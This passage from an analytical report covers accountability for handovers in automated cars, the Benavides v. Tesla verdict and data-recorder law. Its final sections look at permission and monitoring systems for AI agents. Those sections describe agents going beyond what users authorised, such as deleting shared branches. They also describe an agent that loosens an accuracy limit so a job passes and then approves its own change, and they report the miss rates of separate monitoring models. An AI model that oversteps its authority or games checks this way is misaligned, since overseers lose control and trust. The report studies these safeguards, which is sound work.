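The argument is persuasive about blame but leaves out much of accountability. Even a blameless company owes the worker an explanation, and it may not be able to give one. When someone is to blame, it may still be impossible to identify that person among dozens of engineers in three companies. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) suggests splitting the concept of a responsibility gap into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". That would at least separate the difficulty of finding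 the responsible person from the failure to control the machine.

Other critics find meaningful human control too vague to test. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) build on the theory in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, but note that its original version does not specify whose reasons, or which of them, a system should track. A carmaker could choose the customer's convenience as the reason to track and still truthfully report that its car tracks human reasons.

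Testing wouldn't settle whose reasons should count, but both conditions can be tested once someone has chosen the reasons. For tracking, a laboratory could keep the road and traffic the same, vary only the driver's fitness, and check whether the system's decision changes. For tracing, a regulator could ask the manager who approved the threshold to predict what the system will do in fifty recorded situations, then run the system on them. A manager who is often wrong doesn't understand the system well enough to answer for it.

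### When the nearest person takes the blame

The wrong person can also be held responsible. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human takes the blame for a system's failure. The term refers to the part of a car that gives way in a crash to protect the people inside, except that here a person takes the damage.

A mediating system could shift blame to the driver by giving up control at a bad moment. If it returns the wheel two seconds before a collision, the record will show that the driver was in control at impact. A fairer rule would count the automation as driving until the driver has had the time she needs to take over. Designers would then gain no advantage in the record from a late transfer.

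People who have no real choice may not feel responsible, whatever the record shows. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to watch videos from a simulated delivery drone that ran into ten critical situations. Each time, participants had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI system left all six actions available to some participants. For the rest, it greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the last situation, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated who was responsible.

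Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else, and felt they had contributed less to the crash and known less about the situation. Having two, four or six actions made no significant difference. Participants with less choice did not hold the developer, who had designed the restriction, more responsible. The results for the AI system are less clear. The abstract reports no change in its perceived responsibility, but the detailed results include a significant difference between having one action and having six.

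The single-action group also made the most accurate decisions in the first nine situations, because the only action left was the correct one. People left with two or four actions weren't significantly more accurate than those left with six. In this experiment, the restriction improved safety only when it removed the choice that made people feel responsible.

Participants could formally reject any action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because rejecting an action couldn't save the drone. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice. A driver who hears "Take the wheel now" is in a similar position if the car will otherwise stop in a lane of moving traffic. The participants were amateurs rating their own responsibility for an imaginary crash, so the experiment doesn't establish how a jury would judge them.

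### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S drove through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 100 km/h with its Autopilot driver assistance on. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the driver had dropped his phone and was bending to look for it. The car hit a couple standing off the road, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

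In a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), Tesla said that a distracted driver had caused the crash and that Autopilot had nothing to do with it. Tesla had succeeded with that defence before. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, in which the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla.

In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom allowed the main claims over the Key Largo crash to go to trial. As Stempel (2025) reports in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*, the driver had admitted that he wasn't driving safely. The judge held that this didn't automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. She also noted that drivers might have trouble finding the warnings about Autopilot's risks in the touchscreen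 manual. In terms of the tracing condition, a jury could find that the driver knew his duty but not his car's limits.

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla could have designed Autopilot differently, for example by restricting it to the roads it was meant for. In August 2025 the jury found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash* reports that jurors faulted the technology for letting him take his eyes off the road and for failing to warn him that the road was ending.

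The payments don't follow those percentages. The jury set compensation at $129 million (The Express Tribune, 2025), and Tesla's third was about $42.6 million. The driver won't pay his share under the verdict because he wasn't a defendant, though he had settled a separate suit. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million.

Both the driver and Tesla could have prevented the death. The driver could have left his phone on the floor, which was the easier and more immediate remedy, so it is reasonable that he bears the larger share of the fault. Tesla could have kept Autopilot off that road, which might also have protected people near other cars with distracted drivers. The verdict divides the fault between them rather than blaming the driver for the whole failure.

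Tesla's $243 million liability depended heavily on the victim being a bystander. If a driver had sued Tesla and the jury had divided the fault in the same way, he would have collected nothing in most American states, even though the same design had contributed to the crash. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers themselves.

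Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in a decision made public in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla has appealed, arguing that the driver's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the collision (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). The plaintiffs replied in September 2026 that the jury had heard enough evidence to find that Autopilot was defective and that the driver had been misled about its safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026).

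The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, lists the appeal as pending and has filed a brief supporting Tesla. It objects to the size of the punitive damages and to any legal duty to adopt safety features that aren't standard in the industry. The second objection matters for mediating systems because they aren't standard either. If the court accepts it, a carmaker may face more legal risk from fitting a fitness monitor that sometimes fails than from leaving one out when its competitors do too. If the court rejects it, a company that could have detected an unfit driver will find it harder to blame the crash on the driver alone.

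## Records, audits and the law

After the crash at the roadworks, somebody has to establish why the car gave control to a driver who had just woken. They have to rely on data that the car stored at the time, and the law determines who may read those data and what they can do with them.

### What a record has to contain

A full record would show who had control, how fit the system judged each party to be, what it proposed and why, what the driver saw and heard, and how she responded. The table compares an invented example with the entries that UN Regulation 157, the rule for automated lane keeping, would require.

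| Time before impact | Full record | Entry under Regulation 157 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 min | Roadworks in 6 minutes; driver asleep, needs 5 minutes to become fit | None |
| 5 min 55 s | Car asks her to take over, using speech, seat vibration and a countdown | Transition demand, planned event |
| 45 s | Her hands are on the wheel and her eyes on the road | None |
| 40 s | Fitness score 71, threshold 70, margin of error 10; system approves the transfer | None |
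| 38 s | She steers, the automation releases control, and the display changes to "You are driving" | Deactivation, override on steering control |
| 0 s | Collision | Trigger from the crash recorder |

An investigator who read only the right-hand column would learn that the driver took the wheel when asked and crashed 38 seconds later. The full record also shows that the system approved her by a margin of one point, even though its score could have been wrong by ten points.

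The investigator must also be able to check the score, so the record should include the eyelid and gaze measurements used to calculate it, the threshold in force and the software version. An expert could then rerun the same software on the same measurements and find the smallest change that would have made it refuse the transfer.

### What cars record now

The 2023 text of United Nations Regulation 157 requires a recorder that logs events including switching the automation on or off, transition demands, emergency manoeuvres, automatic stops and severe failures. Each entry has a date, a time and, where relevant, a reason. The software version must also be identifiable. The recorder also logs when the car reduces or suppresses the driver's input, so it captures some cases in which the automation overrides the driver.

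The times are given to the nearest second and may be wrong by up to one second. If the errors in two entries were independent, a recorded gap of two seconds could really be anything from zero to four. Both entries come from the same clock, so the error in the gap would usually be smaller, but it could still matter in a dispute over a late handover.

Ordinary crash recorders, which UN Regulation 160 covers, store much less about the automation. They save a few seconds of speed, braking and steering data around a crash. At the roadworks, the driver had been steering for 38 seconds, so the recording would show her driving badly but not how she came to be driving. Regulation 157 partly compensates by linking the crash recorder to the automation's recorder. Investigators must be able to retrieve the automation's entries from the last 30 seconds along with the crash data or, if there are no entries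 from that period, at least the last activation and deactivation. The transition demand would be in the automation's recorder unless newer entries had overwritten it.

Together, the two recorders leave out:

- the fitness estimates for the driver and the automation, with their thresholds and margins of error
- offers that the driver refused, and the system's decisions not to make an offer
- the exact words, symbols and signals that the driver received
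- where she looked between the demand and the transfer
- the result of Regulation 157's own attentiveness check

Because of the second omission, some failures go unrecorded. Regulation 157 requires entries only once the automation has been activated. If a drowsy driver is steering by hand and the system wrongly judges her fit, it doesn't offer to take over and leaves no entry. The MEDIATOR project didn't make recording transfers a priority either. Fiorentino and colleagues end with 18 recommendations for regulators and developers, and none of the recommendations' titles mentions it.

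Regulators are extending both devices. In May 2026, the United Kingdom submitted papers, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, on a new crash-recorder entry for driver-assistance status and on what investigators of an American crash needed to know about changes of driving mode. The responsible working group has scheduled its next two revisions of the crash-recorder rules for March 2027 and November 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA*.

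### The UN's global regulation

The requirements of the UN's new regulation on automated driving systems include a data recorder and audited safety management, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* summarises recommendations that such a recorder log when the automation leaves its operational design domain and how it falls back, and that it store continuous data on the vehicle's motion and sensors around a collision.

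A correction proposed in April 2026 in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would require camera images from seven seconds before such an event to seven seconds after it. Investigators could see the road worker in those images, but the images would begin 31 seconds after the transfer.

The regulation isn't in force yet. UN News expected it to take effect about a month after the UN's vehicle forum adopted it in June 2026. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, sets a longer timetable for what will probably be Regulation 185. Countries party to the underlying agreement have six months to object, and the regulation takes effect then unless more than a fifth of them do. That points to late January 2027, which agrees with the official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*.

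Older rules may not be updated to match newer ones. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Sweden's representative asked whether the UN planned to align Regulation 157's recorder with the newer provisions.

### Who answers in Britain and Germany

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a legal role, the "user-in-charge", for a person who is in a position to control a vehicle but isn't controlling it while an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. The user-in-charge generally can't be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives during that time. An authorised company answers to the regulator for the driving instead, and can be fined or lose its authorisation. The user-in-charge keeps a driver's other duties, such as having insurance.

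The main exception to the driver's immunity applies once the car has issued a transition demand and the time allowed for it has run out. A driver who sleeps through the demand could then be liable for how the car moves, although she can do nothing about it. The Act tries to prevent this at the approval stage by requiring demands that the driver can perceive and that give her enough time to prepare.

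A driver who responds quickly can also be at a legal disadvantage. She stops being the user-in-charge when she takes the wheel, because the definition covers only someone who isn't controlling the vehicle. In the roadworks case, a prosecutor could treat her as an ordinary driver from that moment, 38 seconds before the crash. A court could still consider that she had just woken, but she would need evidence of what the car had detected about her condition.

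These provisions aren't yet in force. According to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, full implementation is expected in the second half of 2027. The government is still settling the details, and its call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, has sections on transition demands and incident investigation.

Germany kept the driver in her traditional role. Under section 1b of its Road Traffic Act, added in 2017, she may turn her attention away from the road while the automation drives, but must stay alert enough to take over without delay. She must take over when the car signals her to, or when obvious circumstances show that the automation can no longer be used as intended. A sleeping driver would breach that duty, so these rules do not allow MEDIATOR's time-to-sleep case.

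German civil law also presumes that the driver was at fault after a crash unless she proves otherwise, while the vehicle's registered keeper is liable regardless of fault. The driver therefore has a strong interest in the car's data. Section 63a requires the car to store the time and its position when control passes between the driver and the automation, when the car asks the driver to take over and when the automation has a fault. Authorities can demand these data, and so can people who need them for a legal claim after a crash. The holder normally has to delete them after six months, or after three years if the car was in a crash. The position is a useful addition to Regulation 157's list, but the Act doesn't require the car to store the fitness score, so the driver couldn't use these data to prove that the system had nearly rejected her.

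### Suing the manufacturer

A person claiming against the manufacturer doesn't have to prove that any particular engineer was careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers liable for defective products, explicitly including software. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A car sold before then stays under the 1985 rules, even if it crashes years later.

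The injured road worker would have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them. Under the directive, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence in its possession once the claim is plausible, subject to protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the worker may need to show only that a defect or the causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

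A manufacturer can disclose only evidence that exists, so one that never stored fitness scores may be better off in court than a competitor whose records show a score of 71. The rule on excessive difficulty only partly removes this advantage. A legal duty to record the scores would remove more of it, because every manufacturer would then have them.

The directive also treats shared fault differently from the Florida verdict, under which Tesla owed only its third of the compensation. If a defect and a driver's mistake together injure a bystander, the driver's fault doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the bystander, although the manufacturer may try to recover part of the money from the driver. The road worker could therefore collect full compensation without a court first deciding how much of the fault was the driver's.

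### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, contains requirements that seem to fit a mediating system well. They apply to AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk:

- **Article 12** requires the system to log events automatically, so that others can identify risks and monitor how it operates.
- **Article 13** requires instructions that let the organisation using the system interpret its output. They must cover its accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people.
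- **Article 14** requires a design that people can oversee effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

Drivers with narrow eyes would benefit especially from Article 13, but these articles don't apply directly to type-approved cars. Article 2 exempts products under certain older safety laws, including the EU's vehicle-approval regulations, from most of the Act. The Act amends the vehicle-approval regulations so that the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules for AI safety components in vehicles. For now, a carmaker's duties come from vehicle law. One EU regulation refers to UN Regulation 157 for the approval of automated driving systems.

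An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 also delayed the high-risk duties for the products they do cover, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Duties that were due in August 2026 for listed uses, such as screening job applicants, now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Neither date starts a direct duty for cars, but the delay may still affect them because Commission officials will have less experience with the requirements when they adapt them for vehicles.

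### Whether a log makes anyone answerable

A log helps hold a company accountable only if someone outside the company can read it, has the means to dispute it and can obtain a remedy. Current rules do the most to meet the first of these conditions. Regulation 157 requires that anyone with the right equipment be able to read the data through a standard port, that the manufacturer provide instructions and that the data be protected against tampering, but it leaves it to national law to decide who has a right of access. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises provisions that would let a driver see on the car's display when the automation was switched on and off, with restrictions on the exact times to protect personal data. How far privacy should limit such records is a separate question.

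The recorder's purpose limits its usefulness in court. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working party agreed that the recorder's primary aim was to monitor safety and identify when the automation was in control, though others may use the data to settle liability. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) similarly describes a UN working group that is defining data for safety monitoring and incident investigation. A driver disputing one decision needs the measurements behind it, not just the event codes that may be enough for a regulator comparing thousands of cars.

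She may also have trouble getting data that exist. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that Tesla had said it didn't have key data from the crash in the Florida case, and that an expert working for the plaintiffs later recovered them from the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding anything. The plaintiffs could afford an expert, but someone contesting a traffic fine probably couldn't. An independent body that held a copy of the data and could replay the decision would serve both.

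An incomplete log can also make the driver's position worse, because a court that relied on it would see her decision in more detail than the manufacturer's. If the rules can't require a full record, courts should at least not treat a missing fitness score as evidence that she was fit.

Regulators also need audits, because they can learn little from individual crashes about how often the system goes wrong. If the fitness check wrongly passes one driver in 10,000, an auditor who examines 1,000 random handovers has only about a 10% chance of finding such a case. She is more likely to find one by examining handovers where the score was close to the threshold, or where the driver braked or swerved sharply soon afterwards. The manufacturer shouldn't choose the sample. Regulators also need the power to act on the findings, for example by suspending the feature or ordering a higher threshold, or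 the company could receive the same finding every year.

### When oversight rules protect a flawed system

Ben Green doubts that requiring human oversight makes flawed systems safe. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveys 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep discretion, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that the evidence shows people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect, because they follow bad recommendations, override good ones and rarely notice either mistake.

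He argues that the policies are harmful as well as ineffective. They let agencies adopt faulty or contentious algorithms on the promise that a person will catch the errors, and they shift responsibility from the people who chose the algorithm to the official who operates it. The driver-assistance rules discussed earlier rest on a similar promise, since they allow a car to steer only if a driver supervises it.

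Green wrote about government decisions, such as those on bail and welfare, where an official usually has more than a few seconds to decide. The evidence for cars is more mixed, because drivers sometimes prevent crashes that the automation would have caused. Green's argument applies best to a manufacturer that cites the driver's supervision as its safety measure without testing whether drivers can supervise.

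He proposes moving from human oversight to institutional oversight, in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all, and provide evidence that any human oversight it relies on works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

Vehicle approval already resembles the first stage, because a carmaker must satisfy an authority before selling the car. To meet Green's standard, the carmaker would also have to show that people woken from sleep can pass the fitness check and then drive safely, not just that the check runs as designed. The second stage has no close equivalent. Governments consult on general rules, and Britain's consultation on safety principles closed in September 2026, but the public can't review one company's threshold. A regulator could publish the evidence and invite objections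 when a manufacturer first seeks approval or later relaxes the threshold, since a vote on every software update would be impractical.

Faas and colleagues suggest a more limited remedy based on their drone experiment. They argue that a choice with no useful alternative shouldn't count as human oversight under the AI Act, and that designers should remove bad options only if a meaningful decision remains. They also question whether the law should require a person who adds nothing to safety, since only the group left with no meaningful decision became more accurate. For a driver who has just woken, the practical alternative is a car that can stop safely by itself, with the manufacturer answerable for the stop.

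## The same requirements for AI agents that ask people for permission

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with software tools such as email, file storage or a payment service. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case in which a user asks Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent finds some on a shared server and prepares to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on her own computer.

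In the motorway car, the mediating system decides whether the automation should take over. An AI agent is already doing the task, and the mediating system decides when a person should step in.

### How an agent and its user divide authority

| Arrangement | With the old branches | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Action allowed in advance | The agent lists the branches | The user or the maker, beforehand |
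| Action needing approval | The agent shows the delete command and waits | The user, each time |
| Question | The agent asks how old "old" is | The user, if the agent thinks to ask |
| Return of the task | The agent stops, and the user finishes the job | The user, from then on |

The part that assigns control can be a fixed list of permissions, a separate model or the agent's own judgement. Claude Code's auto mode uses all three. The list allows the agent to read files and search text. The agent can also edit files inside the project folder, since the user can review those changes later. A separate model checks most other actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but mistaken explanation can't affect its decision. After it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to decide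 again. If nobody is there to ask, the program ends, just as a car stops when its driver doesn't respond.

The agent itself decides when to ask a question. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but Anthropic warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments. According to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal safety tests.

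In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) argues that whatever proposes an action shouldn't be its only approver and auditor. He imagines an agent trying to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could make the job finish by loosening an accuracy limit, but that would hide the fault the limit was meant to reveal. If the same agent judged whether the change needed approval, it might decide that it didn't, again to get the job finished. A separate model is a better check, though two models from one company may share some blind spots.

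### How often people approve, interrupt and stop reading

Anthropic's usage study covers late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets these differences as a move from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary.

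That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Many interruptions had little to do with danger. About a third supplied missing context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures therefore don't show that experienced users catch more harmful actions.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. The approval rate alone proves little, since most requests are probably harmless.

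An experiment in the same article gives better evidence of careless approval. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The separate model blocked 89% of the same commands.

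The testers caught only six commands that the model missed, so requiring both checks would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. But the testers' own work was not at risk, and people may check commands more carefully on their own projects. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. The programmer Simon Willison, writing on his weblog (2026), accepted that automatic review is better than constant approvals, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

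An independent survey suggests the inattention isn't limited to paid testers. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, 64% of whom said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was 61%, not significantly different from the rest. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%). This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it probably isn't just that heavy users hear of more problems and also approve more. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

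### How many requests one person can examine

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. Participants who had to approve or deny each action spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18, or about 8 seconds each. At that pace, a person could answer about 450 requests an hour, but these participants allowed 40% of the actions that went beyond the tasks.

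Suppose a developer needs 30 seconds to examine a request properly. She runs three agents, and each makes a request every 30 seconds. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic doesn't depend much on them:

> Requests: 3 agents × 120 an hour = 360 an hour
>
> Time to examine them all: 360 × 30 seconds = 3 hours
>
> Requests she can examine in 15 minutes: 30

If she can spare fifteen minutes in each hour, she can examine 30 of the 360 requests. Something else has to settle the other 330, or the agents have to wait. If she tries to answer all 360 in that time, she has 2.5 seconds for each. She therefore has less control when the agents ask about everything than when they ask only about the 30 requests that most need her judgment.

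### Recognising a dangerous action

In a car, validity depends on measuring how fit each party is to drive. An agent's mediating system instead mostly assesses what an action would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether the user authorised it. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions its customers' agents take are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. In a sample of nearly a million actions, that is still about 8,000. The estimate relies on Claude's own classification of each action.

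Before release, Anthropic tested auto mode's check on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. The check missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, when a user says "clean up", the check has to determine how far that consent extends.

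The check also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, only about one block in six would be correct at these two error rates. Unlike a mistaken takeover in a car, a mistaken block usually only requires the agent to try once more, so the system can be cautious.

An agent can also usually pause without harm, unlike a car travelling at 110 km/h. Mirsky and colleagues note that pausing can still cause harm if the person answers late or some actions are already under way.

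None of these checks measures whether the user is fit to decide. The testers' decline from 17% to 5% suggests that this omission is serious. A simple remedy would be to count the requests a person has recently answered and stop relying on her approval as a safeguard when the number gets too high.

### Setting limits in advance

Human autonomy requires that users be able to set limits without approving every step. Yan tested this by having some participants write standing rules before the simulated day began. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

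These participants blocked a smaller share of the actions that went beyond the assigned tasks than people who were asked to approve every action, by about 20 percentage points. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. When asked, they approved two thirds of the out-of-scope actions. The "never" rules blocked every action they covered, but there were only 16.

The result has two weaknesses. Yan added some people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, and an action that goes beyond the task doesn't necessarily go against the user's wishes. All 31 people asked under their own rules to approve a call to the airport to confirm a flight did so, and they may simply have been glad of the help. That explanation is less convincing for reading private messages, which 74% of those asked under their own rules approved, compared with 35% of people asked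 to approve every action. However, the people most opposed had probably chosen "never" in their rules, so they weren't asked.

No single default is likely to suit everyone. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in how independently they let agents work, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2%. Developers agreed more about when an agent should stop. 65% wanted it to check before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check when instructions were ambiguous.

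*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that agents can stay within their permissions and still exceed what the user intended. One interviewee had refused several requests and couldn't tell whether the agent still respected their limit. A refusal should therefore cover the outcome as well as the command. If a user refuses to let the agent delete shared branches, the agent should treat those branches as off limits until she changes her mind.

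### Showing what consent will do

Unlike a driver who accepts an offer from her car, a user who approves an agent's command may have little idea what will happen next. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval requests in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and attributes 105 partly to problems with user review. In 80 reports, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the request gave them too little information. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

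*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that requests show whether the user could recover from an action, with stronger warnings when she couldn't. For the old branches, a request might read:

> Delete 14 branches from the shared server. Three contain other people's unfinished work. No backup exists.

She can judge this without knowing the command. The survey by Wu and colleagues offers some support for giving people something concrete to check. Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of the old and new code less often approved four types of sensitive action without close review. But more careful developers may be more likely to inspect comparisons, so the survey can't show that the comparisons caused the closer review.

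A better request would still have to be accurate. If the system wrongly reports that a backup exists, the user will more readily approve an action that permanently destroys data. Tests of a new design should therefore include requests that contain errors, as well as accurate requests to take dangerous actions.

### Whether a hasty approval counts

An approval leaves a record that the agent asked and the user agreed. The company could cite this record after a loss, just as a carmaker could point out that the driver had taken the wheel. This defence has some merit because the user chose to run the agent, could have refused the request, and perhaps knew better than anyone what the shared server held.

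The defence is weak if the company knows that people stop reading the requests. If a maker's own testers refused only one dangerous command in twenty after 50 requests, the maker can't reasonably present a user's sixtieth approval as a considered decision. Like the drone operators who had only one available action, users can formally consent without having a real choice. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, which may come from an employer.

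Users should therefore bear more responsibility for an approval when the request showed the consequences, they had time to examine it, and they could refuse without abandoning the task. Someone who deliberately turns off approvals and gives an agent access to a company's live database has more to answer for than someone who clicks "yes" for the sixtieth time. For a default setting, the maker or employer who selected it should be held responsible first.

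DeBardeleben explains why responsibility can't rest with the agent. A human operator knows that she may lose her job or professional standing for misconduct. Engineers can retrain an agent or shut it down, but it has no career to lose, so the consequences fall on the people and institutions around it. He concludes that an organisation's liability has to take the form of controls and records before the agent acts, or it will apply only after the damage is done. In Wu and colleagues' survey, only 20% of developers reported logging or auditing what their agents did.

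Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The experiment with paid testers supports that argument, but it doesn't show that an automatic check is enough. Regulators could instead require companies to show that the check they rely on, human or automatic, catches a stated share of dangerous actions. That would also serve the purpose of the AI Act's oversight article better than approval requests that people accept without reading.

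### Authority that changes as the work goes on

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to fixed permissions and constant requests. Mirsky and colleagues suggest adapting transfer-of-control strategies, which plan a sequence of handovers, to govern when an agent acts, asks for information, seeks authorisation or returns control. The strategy would have to account for whether an action is reversible, how uncertain its result is and whether the person is available. If the user were at lunch, for instance, the agent could list the old branches and wait until she returns to delete them. Mirsky and colleagues add that users should be able to restrict an agent's choices without specifying every action.

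*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes reducing or restoring an agent's authority as the evidence for it changes. The user sets a ceiling that the agent's authority never exceeds. For example, tests might show that a trading agent is reliable in calm markets. If prices start to swing wildly, those tests no longer justify letting it trade alone, so the system might lower the agent's limits or require human approval, even though it hasn't changed.

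Each version of the agent's authority has a number. An order approved under version 41 may still be waiting in a queue when new evidence reduces the agent's limit and creates version 42. The system checks the number just before the order takes effect and rejects the order if the number is out of date. An ordinary permission list can miss this problem, because an approval that was sound when the user gave it may be unsound a minute later. Shajari tested the method only with simulated trades, and it requires someone to identify in advance which changes undermine which evidence.

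Baum and colleagues want people to do more of the oversight before an agent acts. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. Approving each reply would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and reviewing overall patterns would be too coarse to protect her commitments. So she gives the agent rules and values to follow beforehand, such as never discussing unpublished results, and conditions for referring a case to her, such as a message from a journalist. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the rules.

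They call this anticipatory oversight and intend it to complement intervention during the work. It also changes the basis of responsibility. The head of the group would have to answer for what the agent did, even if she wasn't at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. Answering for it means explaining the decision, which is a lighter burden than being blamed.

Baum and colleagues recognise that anticipatory oversight can fail when the user specifies the rules badly, the system translates them wrongly, the agent doesn't comply, or the user inspects the results carelessly. In Yan's experiment, participants could settle matters in advance but still chose "ask" for four in five rules. The method may therefore work better if the system shows people realistic cases when they write their rules, and prompts them to review any "ask" rule whose requests they have approved many times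 and never refused.

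## Where the requirements conflict, and how designers can settle it

Two values conflict when they favour different designs and neither always outweighs the other. For example, the need for records can conflict with privacy. A user who wants to revise an agent's standing rules needs a record of the requests she has approved, but that record may contain her private messages. In a car, a record that could justify a transfer of control has to describe the driver's face.

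Suppose the motorway car offers to take over from the drowsy driver and she refuses. The system estimates a 60% chance that she is unfit to drive. Using the invented figures from earlier, leaving her in control would cause 6.4 serious crashes per million such stretches, and switching control to the car would cause 5. The designers must already have decided how closely the car may monitor her, how it should justify its estimate, and who is accountable for a crash if she keeps driving.

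### Privacy against monitoring and records

Better measurement tends to be more intrusive. Fiorentino and colleagues surveyed outside experts, whose suggestions included monitoring drivers' emotions and fitting an alcohol test that could stop the engine from starting. Engineers also need large amounts of data from real people, some of them short of sleep, to calibrate the cameras.

EU Regulation 2019/2144 requires drowsiness and distraction warnings in new cars, but Article 6 confines their data to a "closed-loop system". The warning systems may not continuously record or retain more data than they need for their purpose. They must delete the data immediately after processing and never give third parties access to it. Under the same article, crash recorders may not store anything that would identify the car or its owner.

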